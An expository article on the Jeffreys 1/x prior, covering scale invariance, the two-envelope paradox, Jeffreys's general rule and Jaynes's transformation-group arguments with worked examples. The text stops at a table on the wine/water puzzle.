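# The Jeffreys prior 1/x: scale invariance and the question of unbiased expectations

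## Priors, densities and the two-envelope problem

The Jeffreys prior for a positive quantity has a density at x proportional to 1/x. Statisticians use it when they know that a number is above zero but have no idea of its order of magnitude. The number might be the typical size of a measurement error or the rate at which a machine breaks down. The prior is named after the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. His name is also used for a more general method of building priors, which gives 1/x for some quantities and other densities for others, so the name "1/x prior" is less ambiguous.

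The Jeffreys prior 1/x also appears in the two-envelope problem, a puzzle about two envelopes of money, where people disagree about what the prior implies. The disagreement is more about arithmetic than philosophy, and understanding it takes only a few ideas from elementary probability.

### From prior to posterior

A prior describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) illustrates this with a drawer of five coins: two fair coins (type A), two that land heads with probability 0.6 (type B), and one that lands heads with probability 0.9 (type C). Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once without letting you see it, and reports heads. The problem is to infer the coin's type.

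The prior is the set of probabilities before the toss, which the contents of the drawer fix at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability of the observed data, here one head, if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying each prior probability by the corresponding likelihood, then rescaling the products to sum to one, gives the posterior, the distribution that describes belief after seeing the data.

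| Coin | Prior | Likelihood of heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.323 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.387 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.290 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.62 | 1 |

Type B is now the most probable, although its probability has fallen slightly from 0.4. Type C has gained most, since such a coin is likely to land heads, but its prior was too low for it to become the most probable. Because the final step rescales the probabilities, only the ratios between the prior weights matter, so weights of 4, 4 and 2 would have produced the same posterior.

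An expected value is an average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. A conditional expectation is the same average with the weights updated for something one has learned. In the drawer, the expected chance of heads for the coin in hand is 0.62 before the toss. After one head it is about 0.655, because the posterior gives more weight to the bent coins. Blitzstein and Hwang, in the textbook chapter *Conditional expectation*, call confusing conditional and unconditional expectations "a dangerous mistake". In their example, a man of thirty hears that life expectancy in his country is eighty. He should not conclude that he has fifty years left on average, because the figure of eighty includes people who died before thirty, and he knows he is not one of them.

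### Density, mass and the change of variables

The drawer holds three types of coin, so each type can have its own probability, called a mass. A length or duration can take any value in a range, so no single value has a positive probability; only intervals do. Such a quantity has a density instead of masses, which gives the probability per unit of the quantity.

Suppose x is uniform on 0 to 10. Its density is 0.1 everywhere in that range, and the probability that x lies between 3 and 5 is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. The density is not a probability, as Stanford University's *Probability & Statistics with Applications to Computing* explains, and it can exceed one. For example, a quantity uniform on 0 to 0.1 has density 10. Updating works much as it did for the coins, with densities in place of probability masses.

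If x is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, its density is 0.1. Doubling x spreads the same total probability over the range 0 to 20, so the density drops to 0.05. Probability masses don't change in this way, because each belongs to a single value rather than a range. If x takes the whole values 1 to 10 with probability 0.1 each, then 2x takes the values 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, still with probability 0.1 each.

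The general rule appears, with a short proof, in Lancaster University's *One-to-one Transformations*. Write w for the new variable, and suppose that each w comes from exactly one x. Then

density of w = density of x × |dx/dw|,

where the right-hand side takes its values at the x that corresponds to w. The last term is the Jacobian factor, and it measures how much the change of variable stretches or squeezes intervals near that point. For w = 2x, we have x = w/2, and the factor is 1/2 everywhere. It is an easy half to lose, particularly for anyone who has been working with masses, where no such factor exists.

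For w = x², the factor |dx/dw| = 1/(2√w) varies with w, and the density of w on 0 to 100 is 1/(20√w). That is 0.05 at w = 1 and about 0.0056 at w = 81, a ninefold difference. Squaring maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself but maps 9 to 10 onto 81 to 100, which is nineteen units long. Both intervals of x carry probability 0.1, so the density is lower over the longer interval of w. Thus x² is not uniform, and it has an even chance of falling below 25, a quarter of the way along its range.

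A person who knows nothing about x presumably knows nothing about x² either. The two cannot both be uniform, and the person's ignorance gives no reason to choose one over the other. This is a problem for anyone who takes x to be uniform because they know nothing about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates the problem using the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. If side length is uniformly distributed, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. A cube with a side of half a foot has a face area of a quarter of a square foot, so if face area is uniform instead, the probability is 1/4. If volume is uniform, it is 1/8. The same event gets three different probabilities, and assuming that other powers of the length are uniform would give an unlimited number of others. Paradoxes of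 this kind go back to Joseph Bertrand in 1889.

Equal probabilities can be reasonable. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no clue which, it is hard to object to assigning 1/3 to each, as the encyclopedia entry acknowledges. The difficulty arises with continuous quantities, because calling a distribution "uniform" is incomplete until you specify the variable in which it is uniform.

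### Equal weight for every factor of ten

The 1/x prior is uniform in the logarithm of x. The weight it puts between two values a and b is the area under 1/x between them, ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of the two values. The intervals from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1000 therefore each get a weight of ln 10, about 2.3. Every doubling, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1000, gets ln 2, about 0.69.

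A uniform prior on 1 to 1000 puts about 90% of its probability between 100 and 1000, and less than 1% between 1 and 10. That is a rather strong assumption for someone who cannot say whether a sum is a few dollars or several hundred. The 1/x prior, restricted to the same range, gives a third of its probability to each of the intervals 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1000.

The logarithm is used because a prior uniform in log x has the density 1/x, which keeps the same form when x changes units or is raised to a power. Vázquez (2012) cites both properties in its favour in *The two envelopes probability paradox*. The cube factory's side, area and volume would all get priors of the same form.

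The prior 1/x gives equal weight to every factor of ten. These factors continue without end, up towards infinity and down towards zero, so the total weight is infinite. No constant can scale an infinite total to one, so statisticians call the prior improper.

### Two envelopes

Someone thinks of an amount x, writes one check for x dollars and another for 2x, and seals them in identical envelopes. You pick one at random, open it and find y dollars. Should you keep the y dollars or swap them for z, the unseen amount in the other envelope?

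The two-envelope problem descends from a paradox that the mathematician Maurice Kraitchik published in the 1940s. Two men bet on who has the finer necktie, and each reasons that the bet favours him. The statistician Sandy Zabell turned the bet into an exchange of envelopes in 1988, and the economist Nalebuff put it to readers of his puzzle column in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*.

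The naive argument for swapping is short. You picked at random, so you are as likely to hold the smaller amount as the larger. If you hold the smaller, z is 2y; if the larger, z is y/2. The expected value of z is therefore

½ × 2y + ½ × y/2 = 5y/4.

If you find $100 in your envelope, the other holds $200 or $50, which average $125. Swapping therefore seems to bring an expected gain of 25%, and the same calculation works for any amount y.

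This is suspicious because a second player who opens the other envelope can reason the same way and expect to gain 25% by trading with you. The total in the two envelopes is fixed, so whatever one of you gains the other loses, and you cannot both be right to expect a profit in dollars. *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* (Gill, 2020) takes as standard a version in which the envelopes stay sealed. The result is then even more absurd, because after swapping you can apply the argument to your new envelope, swap back, and go on forever.

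The problem is the probability of one half. A random pick guarantees an even chance of holding the smaller amount before you look, but the argument requires an even chance *given that you have seen y*. That is a posterior probability, which requires a prior. MathWorld's *Two Envelopes Paradox* places the error at this step.

The probability of 1/2 is correct in a variant described by Nalebuff, in which someone puts money in an envelope for Ali and then tosses a coin to decide whether Baba's envelope gets double that amount or half of it. The coin toss does not depend on Ali's amount, so she can learn nothing about the result from her amount, and the expected value of Baba's envelope is 5/4 of hers. In the ordinary game, the pair of amounts is fixed first, so the observed amount y may be evidence of which pair it was.

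Suppose the envelopes hold checks for x and 2x, and you find $100 in yours. Either x is 50 and you hold the larger check, or x is 100 and you hold the smaller. You had a one-in-two chance of picking the $100 check either way, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If you had thought x = 50 three times as probable as x = 100, the posterior probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and the expected value of z, the amount in the other envelope, is ¾ × 50 + ¼ × 200, or $87.50, so you do better on average by keeping your envelope. If you had thought the two values of x equally probable, the expected value would be $125, as in the naive argument. This calculation uses probability masses on two amounts, but a prior spread continuously over all positive amounts requires densities.

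Deciding before you open an envelope is a different problem from deciding afterwards. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, separates the versions with and without "peeking", and treats the simplest argument for switching without peeking as a confusion between an actual amount and an expected one. If you know that the envelopes hold $50 and $100 but not which is which, each has an expected value of $75, although neither contains $75. More generally, a random pick gives y and z the same distribution, so if the average of x is finite, they have the same expected value, one and a half times that average. You therefore have no reason to switch while the envelopes are sealed. Once you have seen y, the relevant number is the conditional expectation of z given y, which may well be above y for some amounts and below it for others.

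The two decisions are still connected, though. As Gill points out, you can reason about what you would do if you found any particular amount, without opening the envelope. If swapping were favourable for every amount you could find, it seems you might as well swap unopened. A conditional expectation of 5y/4 at every y would therefore conflict with the symmetry of the sealed envelopes. An even expectation, meaning a conditional expectation of exactly y at every y, would be consistent with that symmetry.

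If a player knows nothing about the sums involved, the checks might be for pennies or for millions, so the 1/x prior, which gives equal weight to every scale, looks like the natural choice. Because it treats all scales alike, it might also seem to favor neither envelope. Vázquez reports it as "standard lore" that the 1/x prior makes the two envelopes equal in expectation, but disputes this claim.

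## How scale changes and powers single out 1/x

Many densities spread belief over all the positive numbers, so someone who knows nothing about x needs a reason to choose 1/x. Harold Jeffreys gave a one-line algebraic argument that starts from the fact that two people can describe the same unknown using different powers of it.

### A quantity and its powers

In *Theory of Probability* (first published in 1939), Jeffreys (1948) pointed out that scientists often have no grounds for preferring a quantity to one of its powers. Some methods of measuring the charge on an electron give e, and others give e². Similarly, a chemist can describe a substance by its density or by the reciprocal, its specific volume (volume per unit of mass). If one chemist assigns a uniform prior to density and another assigns one to specific volume, they will disagree about the probabilities before taking any measurements.

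Suppose w = x^m. Then dw = m x^(m−1) dx, and dividing by w gives

dw/w = m dx/x.

The left side is the weight a 1/w prior puts on a short interval of w, and the right side is m times the weight a 1/x prior puts on the matching interval of x. Since m is constant, it drops out when the weights are rescaled (if m is negative, only its absolute value matters). Both chemists can therefore use a prior of the same form without contradicting each other.

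The cube factory is a numerical example of this, provided its cubes have a minimum size. If the sides range from 0.01 to 1 foot with a density proportional to 1/x, the probability that a side is at most 0.1 foot is 1/2, because 0.1 is halfway between 0.01 and 1 on a logarithmic scale. Face areas then range from 0.0001 to 1 square foot, and the cubes with sides up to 0.1 foot have face areas up to 0.01 square foot. A 1/x prior on area also gives these cubes a probability of 1/2, as does a 1/x prior on volume.

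The argument was not entirely new. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, find it in a 1923 paper by Lhoste. They also quote Jeffreys's earlier book, *Scientific Inference* (1931), in which he played down the infinite total because very small and very large values could be left out. Jeffreys was arguing against the habit of using a uniform prior for everything because Bayes and Laplace had used one for some things, which he compared to believing that an oven that has once cooked roast beef can never cook anything else.

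### Solving the scale condition

A change of units leads to 1/x by another route. Let f be the density of x, and suppose a second person uses a unit that makes every number a times as large, so that they record w = ax. The Jacobian factor is 1/a, so the first person's beliefs, translated into the second person's units, have the density (1/a) f(w/a). But the second person knows just as little, and would have written down f(w). The two agree only if f(w) = (1/a) f(w/a). Substituting w = ax turns this into

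f(x) = a f(ax), for all positive x and a.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes later argued that a prior expressing ignorance must satisfy this condition. Not everyone agrees, but the form of f follows from the condition by algebra. Setting x = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a. Since a can be any positive number, f must be a constant divided by its argument.

The prior 1/x is uniform in log x. If f(x) = k/x and u = ln x, the Jacobian factor is e^u, so the density of u is (k/e^u) × e^u = k. Multiplying x by a adds ln a to u, so a prior meets the scale condition only if its density in u is unchanged by every shift, which means that density must be flat.

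### Two multipliers are enough

That derivation used invariance under every possible multiplier. Gill shows that two multipliers are enough if the ratio of their logarithms is irrational, as in his example of 2 and e.

The numbers 2 and 10 also work, since no positive whole power of 2 is a whole power of 10. Doubling a quantity ten times and dividing it by ten three times multiplies it by 1.024, so a prior unchanged by doubling and by multiplying by ten is also unchanged by a step of 2.4%. Other combinations give steps as small as you like, and a distribution of log x unchanged by arbitrarily small shifts has to be uniform.

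Invariance under doubling alone is a much weaker condition. You can choose any density you like between 1 and 2, then copy it onto 2 to 4 at half the height, onto 4 to 8 at a quarter of the height, and so on in both directions. For example, if all the weight between 1 and 2 lies between 1 and 1.5, the copies fall on 2 to 3, 4 to 6 and 8 to 12. Every doubling gets equal weight, yet this prior rules out the value 7. Also requiring invariance under multiplying by ten would exclude this prior, because multiplying by ten moves the first block to 10 to 15, which doesn't match the copies. Requiring invariance under multiplying by 8 would add nothing, since that is the same as doubling three times.

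Gill's result covers locally bounded measures, which here means measures that give finite weight to any interval between two positive numbers. Without that condition, one exception is the measure that puts an equal mass on every number reachable from 1 by multiplying and dividing by 2 and 10. Multiplying by 2 or 10 leaves this measure unchanged, but every interval of positive numbers, however short, contains infinitely many of the masses.

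### Priors that keep only their shape

The argument from units has a gap. The scale condition requires two densities to be equal, including their constant factors. But only the ratios between prior weights affect a posterior, so the priors 1/x and 7/x give the same posterior. A fairer condition would require only that f(ax) be proportional to f(x), and many more priors satisfy it.

Consider a power prior, x^-s. With w = ax, its density becomes

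(1/a) × (w/a)^-s = a^(s−1) w^-s,

which is the same power with a different constant. In particular, a prior that is uniform over all positive lengths in metres is uniform in centimetres too. So a change of units can't embarrass someone who prefers the uniform prior, and it can't embarrass someone who prefers 1/x² either.

Statisticians call priors that keep their shape in this way "relatively invariant". Hartigan (1964), in *Invariant Prior Distributions*, concluded that invariance techniques rarely determine a prior exactly, and he offered some "less compelling" methods for settling the choice of prior. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, describe the class of relatively invariant priors as much larger than the class of invariant ones.

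Jeffreys came to the same family by thinking about physical dimensions. If x is a length, its prior density can't involve sin x, because the sine of a length has no meaning. Nor can it involve the ratio of x to some fixed length, because an ignorant person has no such length to use. That leaves a constant times 1/x^s. To choose s, Jeffreys compared the prior weight below any value c with the weight above it. For s below 1, which includes the uniform prior, the weight below c is finite and the weight above is infinite, so x would be certain to exceed c. For s above 1, x would be certain to fall below c. Both weights are infinite and their ratio is undetermined only when s = 1, which Jeffreys thought was the right result for ignorance.

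Robert and colleagues call this step indefensible. It does rely on treating a finite weight divided by an infinite one as a probability. Once x has a smallest and a largest possible value, both weights are finite for every s, so the indeterminacy at s = 1 disappears. Still, Jeffreys's idea that ignorance shouldn't favour the very large over the very small is reasonable. Taking reciprocals expresses that idea without infinities, since it swaps large values with small ones.

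For w = x^m, the change-of-variables rule turns x^-s into a power prior on w with the new exponent

s′ = 1 + (s − 1)/m.

The exponent stays the same only if m = 1, which changes nothing, or if s = 1. Squaring turns the uniform prior into one with s′ = 1/2, which is the 1/√w found earlier. Taking reciprocals turns s into 2 − s, so the uniform prior becomes 1/x² and vice versa.

| Prior on x | Weight on 1 to 10 | Weight on 10 to 100 | Weight on 100 to 1000 | Resulting prior on w = 1/x |
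|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform (s = 0) | 9 | 90 | 900 | 1/w² |
| 1/x (s = 1) | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1/w |
| 1/x² (s = 2) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | uniform |

The middle columns of the table show the other way to close the gap, which is to require equal weights. Comparing the weights of two intervals makes sense even for an improper prior, because the constant cancels. Under the uniform prior, a length is a hundred times as likely to lie between 1 and 10 metres as between 1 and 10 centimetres. Only 1/x gives equal weight to these two intervals and to every other pair that differs only in scale. This requirement is a substantive assumption that doesn't follow from a change of units alone.

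Jeffreys wrote that dx/x is the only rule that powers leave unchanged. Strictly, that is true only if the rule must also survive a change of units. The density 1/(x√|ln x|) also keeps its shape when x is raised to any power, as you can check by working with ln x. But it has a spike at x = 1, which could be one dollar or one cent depending on the unit. Only 1/x keeps its shape under both powers and changes of unit, even if we don't require equal weights.

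### Changes that alter the 1/x prior

Adding a constant does change the prior. A density of 1/T for absolute temperature becomes 1/(C + 273.15) in degrees Celsius, rather than 1/C. Celsius temperatures can also be negative. The 1/x prior suits quantities with a natural zero.

Most other relabellings fail too, even those that turn positive numbers into positive numbers. Let w = ln(1 + x), which runs from zero to infinity just as x does. If x has the density 1/x, then w has the density 1/(1 − e^-w), which is close to 1/w when w is small but almost flat when w is large. Someone who applied the 1/x rule directly to w would get 1/w instead.

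Robert and colleagues criticise Jeffreys for passing over such cases in his main argument, though they grant that powers matter more to a physicist because a power of a length or a charge has meaningful units. Jeffreys did admit the difficulty when he discussed proportions. If p lies between 0 and 1, then p/(1 − p) can be any positive number, and applying the 1/x rule to it gives p the density 1/(p(1 − p)). But −ln p can also be any positive number, and the same rule then gives p the density 1/(p|ln p|). Jeffreys concluded that proportions need a separate hypothesis. He also thought the first density too extreme, since a sample all of one type would make it certain that the whole population was of that type.

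### Jeffreys's general rule

In 1946 Jeffreys published a rule for choosing priors that gives equivalent results under every smooth change of variable. The rule takes into account how the data depend on the unknown, as well as the range of values the unknown can take.

Suppose that an unknown θ determines the probabilities of the data. A small change in θ alters those probabilities a little or a lot, and a standard way to measure the effect is the Fisher information, which carries the name of the statistician R. A. Fisher. To find it, take the logarithm of the probability (or density) of the data, differentiate with respect to θ, square the result and average over the data that θ would produce:

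I(θ) = E[(d ln f(data | θ) / dθ)²].

Jeffreys's general rule sets the prior proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. With several unknowns, I(θ) is a matrix, and the rule uses the square root of its determinant.

The rule still holds after relabelling because of the chain rule. If w is another label for θ, then differentiating with respect to w multiplies the derivative by dθ/dw, so I(w) = I(θ) × (dθ/dw)². Its square root is √I(θ) × |dθ/dw|, which includes the Jacobian factor that a change of variables requires. Jeffreys reached the formula by using a distance between probability distributions that doesn't depend on their labels. Over a small step dθ, the squared distance is proportional to I(θ) dθ². The rule therefore gives equal weight to steps that are equally easy to detect in data.

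Take a measurement x from a normal distribution with known mean μ and unknown spread σ. Apart from a constant,

ln f = −ln σ − (x − μ)²/(2σ²).

The variable t = (x − μ)/σ has a standard normal distribution. The derivative of the log density with respect to σ is (t² − 1)/σ. The average of (t² − 1)² is 2, so I(σ) = 2/σ², and the prior is proportional to 1/σ. The normal shape affects only the factor 2. For any scale parameter σ, meaning one that only stretches a distribution of fixed shape, the derivative is a function of t divided by σ. The general rule therefore gives 1/σ, in agreement with the 1/x rule, as long as the average of that function's square is finite.

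### Where the two rules disagree

The general rule and the 1/x rule give different priors for the rate of a Poisson process, in which events such as radioactive decays occur independently at a steady average rate λ. The number of events n in one unit of time has log probability n ln λ − λ plus a term without λ, and the derivative with respect to λ is (n − λ)/λ. Since the variance of n is λ, the information is 1/λ and the general rule gives 1/√λ. The 1/x rule gives 1/λ. Robert and colleagues explain that Jeffreys used 1/λ in an earlier part of his book, on grounds of scale. They add that he overlooked the drawback that, if no events occur, the posterior under 1/λ still has infinite weight near zero. The posterior under 1/√λ has a finite total.

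Suppose instead that you time the wait t until the first event. The density of t is λe^(−λt), and the derivative of its logarithm is 1/λ − t. The variance of t is 1/λ², so the general rule gives the prior 1/λ. The rule's prior for the same unknown rate therefore depends on whether you plan to count events or time the wait.

The statistician Dennis Lindley, who had attended Jeffreys's lectures, saw this dependence as a mistake. In *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, Lindley (2010) used the example of a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads. If you toss the coin a fixed number of times, the general rule gives the prior 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). If you toss until you have a fixed number of heads, it gives 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Your knowledge of the coin before the first toss is the same in both cases. If the prior is meant to describe that knowledge, this is a serious objection.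 The 1/x rule avoids it because it does not depend on the experiment.

The second disagreement arises when a normal distribution's mean μ and standard deviation σ are both unknown. The information about μ is 1/σ² and the information about σ is 2/σ², with no cross term. The determinant is 2/σ⁴, so the general rule gives 1/σ². Taking μ as uniform and applying the 1/x rule to σ gives 1/σ instead.

Jeffreys rejected his own general rule here. With k unknown means and one common spread, the rule gives 1/σ^(k+1), which Kass and Wasserman explain has a consequence he found unacceptable. With thirty observations in total and the same pooled variance, you would be no less certain of each mean when estimating ten means than when estimating one. The rule can also underestimate the spread. If you measure each of many objects twice, the posterior for σ² settles near half the true value. Jeffreys's remedy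 was to treat the means separately and apply the rule to σ with the means held fixed, which brings back 1/σ. Datta and Ghosh (1996), in *On the Invariance of Noninformative Priors*, report more generally that the rule performs poorly when a problem contains unknowns that nobody is trying to estimate.

The difference between keeping the same weights and keeping only the same shape also matters when the mean μ is unknown as well as σ. Changing the unit and origin of the measurements turns μ into a + bμ and σ into bσ. The prior 1/σ² keeps the same weights under this change, while 1/σ keeps only its shape, because its weights all change by the factor b. Requiring equal weights therefore leads to 1/x for a single positive quantity, but to 1/σ² here, which Jeffreys rejected for problems with an unknown mean. Kass and Wasserman report that statisticians generally prefer 1/σ in practice. One of its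 advantages is that intervals with 95% posterior probability also contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. One of Hartigan's methods gives σ^-5 for the same problem, which suggests that invariance alone does little to determine the prior.

### Jeffreys, Fisher and the third observation

Jeffreys had offered a different argument for 1/σ in 1932. Of three independent measurements of the same quantity, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the probability that the third falls between the first two is 1/3. Jeffreys held that someone who knows neither the mean nor the spread should still say 1/3 after seeing the first two measurements, whatever the distance between them. He then showed that this requires the prior 1/σ, along with a uniform prior on the mean.

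He is right. With these priors, the predictive distribution for the third reading is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. It is centred midway between the first two readings, and the probability that the third reading falls between them is (2/π) × arctan(1/√3), or exactly 1/3. A prior of 1/σ² on the spread would give 1/2 instead. Among the power priors σ^-s, only s = 1 gives 1/3, because the probability rises steadily with s.

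Fisher objected that 1/3 is an average over all possible pairs of first readings. Suppose the spread σ is known to be 1. If the first two readings lie 0.05 either side of the true mean, the third has only a 4% chance of falling between them. If they lie 2 either side, it has a 95% chance. The chance averages 1/3 over all pairs whatever the value of σ, so the average can't show which values of σ are more plausible. Jeffreys replied that he was talking about probability given what a person knows, not frequencies in repeated trials. A person who has no idea of σ can't tell whether a gap between two readings is narrow or wide.

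Fisher was right that symmetry among three readings doesn't establish 1/3 once two of them are known. Using 1/3 at that point is an additional assumption about ignorance, and Jeffreys calculated which prior goes with it. The naive argument for switching envelopes rests on a similar assumption, that the chance of holding the smaller amount is even after you have seen y because it was even before you looked.

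The controversy ran through 1933 and 1934. *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys* (Aldrich, 2005) describes how Jeffreys came to it as a physicist who had been reworking the theory of errors used in astronomy and seismology, and later wrote a full Bayesian treatment of statistics, *Theory of Probability*.

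## Jaynes's argument from equivalent problems, and objections to it

Only the 1/x prior gives equal weight to any two intervals that differ only in scale, but this doesn't explain why someone who knows nothing about x should weight them equally. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gave the best-known answer. He was arguing against statisticians such as Leonard Savage, who treated a prior as a personal opinion on which two people with the same information could reasonably disagree. Jaynes thought personal opinions belonged to psychology, and he wanted rules by which people with the same information would arrive at the same prior.

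### From the same information to the same prior

The argument has four steps.

1. If you have the same prior information in two problems, you should assign the same prior in both.
2. You are completely ignorant of a quantity's scale if a change of scale would leave the problem looking exactly as it did.
3. In that case, the problems before and after the change involve the same prior information, so the prior must be the same function in both.
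4. Both priors describe one and the same physical quantity, so the change-of-variables rule must also connect them.

Jaynes thought the first step was "psychologically impossible to quarrel with", although he knew that Savage's school disputed it. The second step is a definition that replaces the vague phrase "I have no idea of the scale" with an operation you can write down.

His example is a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ. Two observers, Mr. X and Mr. X′, time the process with watches that run at different speeds. Suppose Mr. X's watch ticks once a second and Mr. X′'s ticks once a minute, so that a rate of λ per tick on Mr. X's watch is 60λ per tick on Mr. X′'s. Let f be Mr. X's prior for the rate on his own watch, and g be Mr. X′'s prior for the rate on his.

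The two men are watching the same process, so they should agree. Rates between 0.1 and 1 per second are the same as rates between 6 and 60 per minute, so the weight that f gives to the first interval must equal the weight that g gives to the second. In symbols, f(λ) = 60 g(60λ). This equation would hold even if both men knew a great deal about the process.

Jaynes says that because neither man knows anything about the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge, so f and g must be the same function. That function gives equal weight to the intervals 0.1 to 1 and 6 to 60. The watches could have differed by any factor q, so f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q, which makes f proportional to 1/λ.

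The argument depends only on λ being a number per unit of time, so it gives 1/λ whether the men count events or time a wait, unlike Jeffreys's general rule. But it requires f and g to have the same constant factor, not just the same shape.

### Indifference among events and among problems

Under the old principle of indifference, you give outcomes equal probabilities if you have no reason to favour any of them. Jaynes called this indifference between events. He distrusted it because it relies on intuition about which outcomes are alike, and in the cube factory example intuition could support a uniform distribution over length, area or volume. He proposed indifference between problems instead, meaning that two problems should get the same answer if they are equivalent given what you know.

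In *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen (1989) gives an example in which reasoning from equivalent problems works perfectly. A traveller wants to cross a river that has two islands. Each island has a bridge to each bank, and a fifth bridge joins the islands. An overnight storm had an independent 50% chance of washing away each bridge. A boatman coming downstream can pass only where bridges have gone. His route has the same layout as the traveller's, with missing bridges in place of intact ones, so the two have the same chance of success. Exactly one of them can succeed, so the traveller's chance is 1/2, and there is no need to go through the 32 combinations of intact and missing bridges.

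In that example, the 50% chance for each bridge is given in the problem. Jaynes wanted symmetry to provide the initial probabilities too. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) stated the idea as a general principle: if a problem has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on anything the problem leaves unspecified. For example, the probability of a poker hand can't depend on the order of the cards before shuffling.

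Jaynes tested the principle on a problem of Bertrand's. A straw falls at random across a circle, and the problem is to find the probability that the chord it marks is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. A chord is that long if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. The probability is 1/2 if the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, 1/4 if the midpoint is uniformly distributed over the circle's area, and 1/3 if the ends of the chord are uniformly distributed around the circumference.

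Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position. Jaynes therefore required the solution to stay the same if either changed slightly, and only the answer of 1/2 met both conditions. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

Jaynes related the circle to a smaller one inside it using conditional probabilities, in which constant factors cancel. Scale invariance alone therefore left a whole family of power densities, including those behind the answers 1/2 and 1/4, and he needed invariance under a change of position to choose between them. The resulting density is uniform in the distance from the centre, rather than proportional to 1/x, even though that distance is a positive quantity in a problem with no specified scale.

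### Why being positive is not enough

Jaynes accepted Jeffreys's 1/x prior for many positive quantities but argued that their being positive did not justify it. His counterexample starts with a location parameter μ, which shifts the data without stretching them. The true length of a table is roughly a location parameter if the measurement errors have a known typical size. Someone ignorant of location should be indifferent to a shift of origin, and the same four steps then give μ a uniform prior on the whole line.

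Now relabel μ with a positive number θ, where μ = θ − 1/θ. As θ runs from zero to infinity, μ runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, and each value of μ corresponds to exactly one θ. Since

dμ = (1 + 1/θ²) dθ,

the prior for θ must be proportional to 1 + 1/θ². It gives a weight of 1.5 to the interval from 1 to 2, 2.25 to the interval from 2 to 4 and 4.125 to the interval from 4 to 8. The 1/x prior would give all three the same weight, so applying it to θ would contradict the uniform prior on μ.

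Jaynes concluded that the 1/x prior applies to scale parameters. A uniform prior on μ becomes the 1/x prior when μ is relabelled as x = e^μ, because adding a constant to μ multiplies e^μ by a constant.

Jaynes used similar reasoning to find a prior for a proportion p, where the 1/x rule alone gives conflicting answers. He imagined a population of people who hold conflicting beliefs about the chance of success in a trial and all receive the same new evidence. Bayes's rule then multiplies each person's odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. He defined total confusion as a state in which the evidence leaves the distribution of beliefs across the population unchanged. The odds x must then have the density 1/x, which gives p the density 1/(p(1 − p)).

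Jeffreys had found this density too extreme because it makes a sample all of one type conclusive. Jaynes thought that scientists do reason like this at the start of an inquiry. A chemist who finds that a small sample from an unlabelled jar dissolves in water immediately infers that the rest will too. After one success and one failure, the posterior is uniform, so Jaynes took the uniform prior to describe someone who already knows that both results are possible.

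The smaller amount x in the envelope game passes Jaynes's test. Before you look, the amount y in your envelope is equally likely to be x or 2x. Doubling x doubles both possible values of y without changing their probabilities, so x is a scale parameter.

### Who chooses the transformations?

Jaynes's method derives a prior from a list of transformations that leave the problem unchanged, so the prior depends on which transformations are listed. For data with unknown mean μ and unknown spread σ, Jaynes used μ → μ + b and σ → aσ. The Jacobian factor is 1/a, which gives the prior 1/σ. But an ordinary change of units and origin also multiplies the mean by a, and the same argument then gives 1/σ².

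Jaynes's transformation is a strange choice because it turns a reading x into ax + (1 − a)μ + b, which you can't calculate without knowing μ. A person could carry out the change of units, but it leads to the prior that Jeffreys rejected. Someone who knows nothing about μ or σ can therefore reach either prior by Jaynes's method, depending on which transformations they think produce an equivalent problem.

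Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, makes a similar objection to Jaynes's solution of Bertrand's problem. He argues that the same symmetries can be implemented mathematically in different ways, depending on how the random selection works, and that Jaynes's method can produce every answer that the principle of indifference can. He describes a simple experiment that supports a symmetry argument but gives a different solution from Jaynes's. The broom-straw results are therefore evidence about one way of selecting chords. Jaynes's method can be convenient once you have defined a selection procedure, but it doesn't determine which procedure to use.

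In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the paradox as a proof that relabelling outcomes does not always preserve the probabilities that indifference assigns to them. Van Fraassen adds that symmetry arguments can correctly predict experimental results only if nature happens to fit the model they start from.

### Wine and water

Richard von Mises's wine/water puzzle is harder for Jaynes. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and the problem is to find the probability that at least half of the mixture is water. The answer depends on which quantity is given the prior.

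| Quantity that receives the prior | Answer from a uniform prior | Answer from a 1/x prior |
|---|---|---|
| Water as a fraction of the total | 0.5 | 0.267 |
| Wine as a fraction of the total | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| Ratio of wine to water | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ratio of water to wine | 0.9 | 0.5 |

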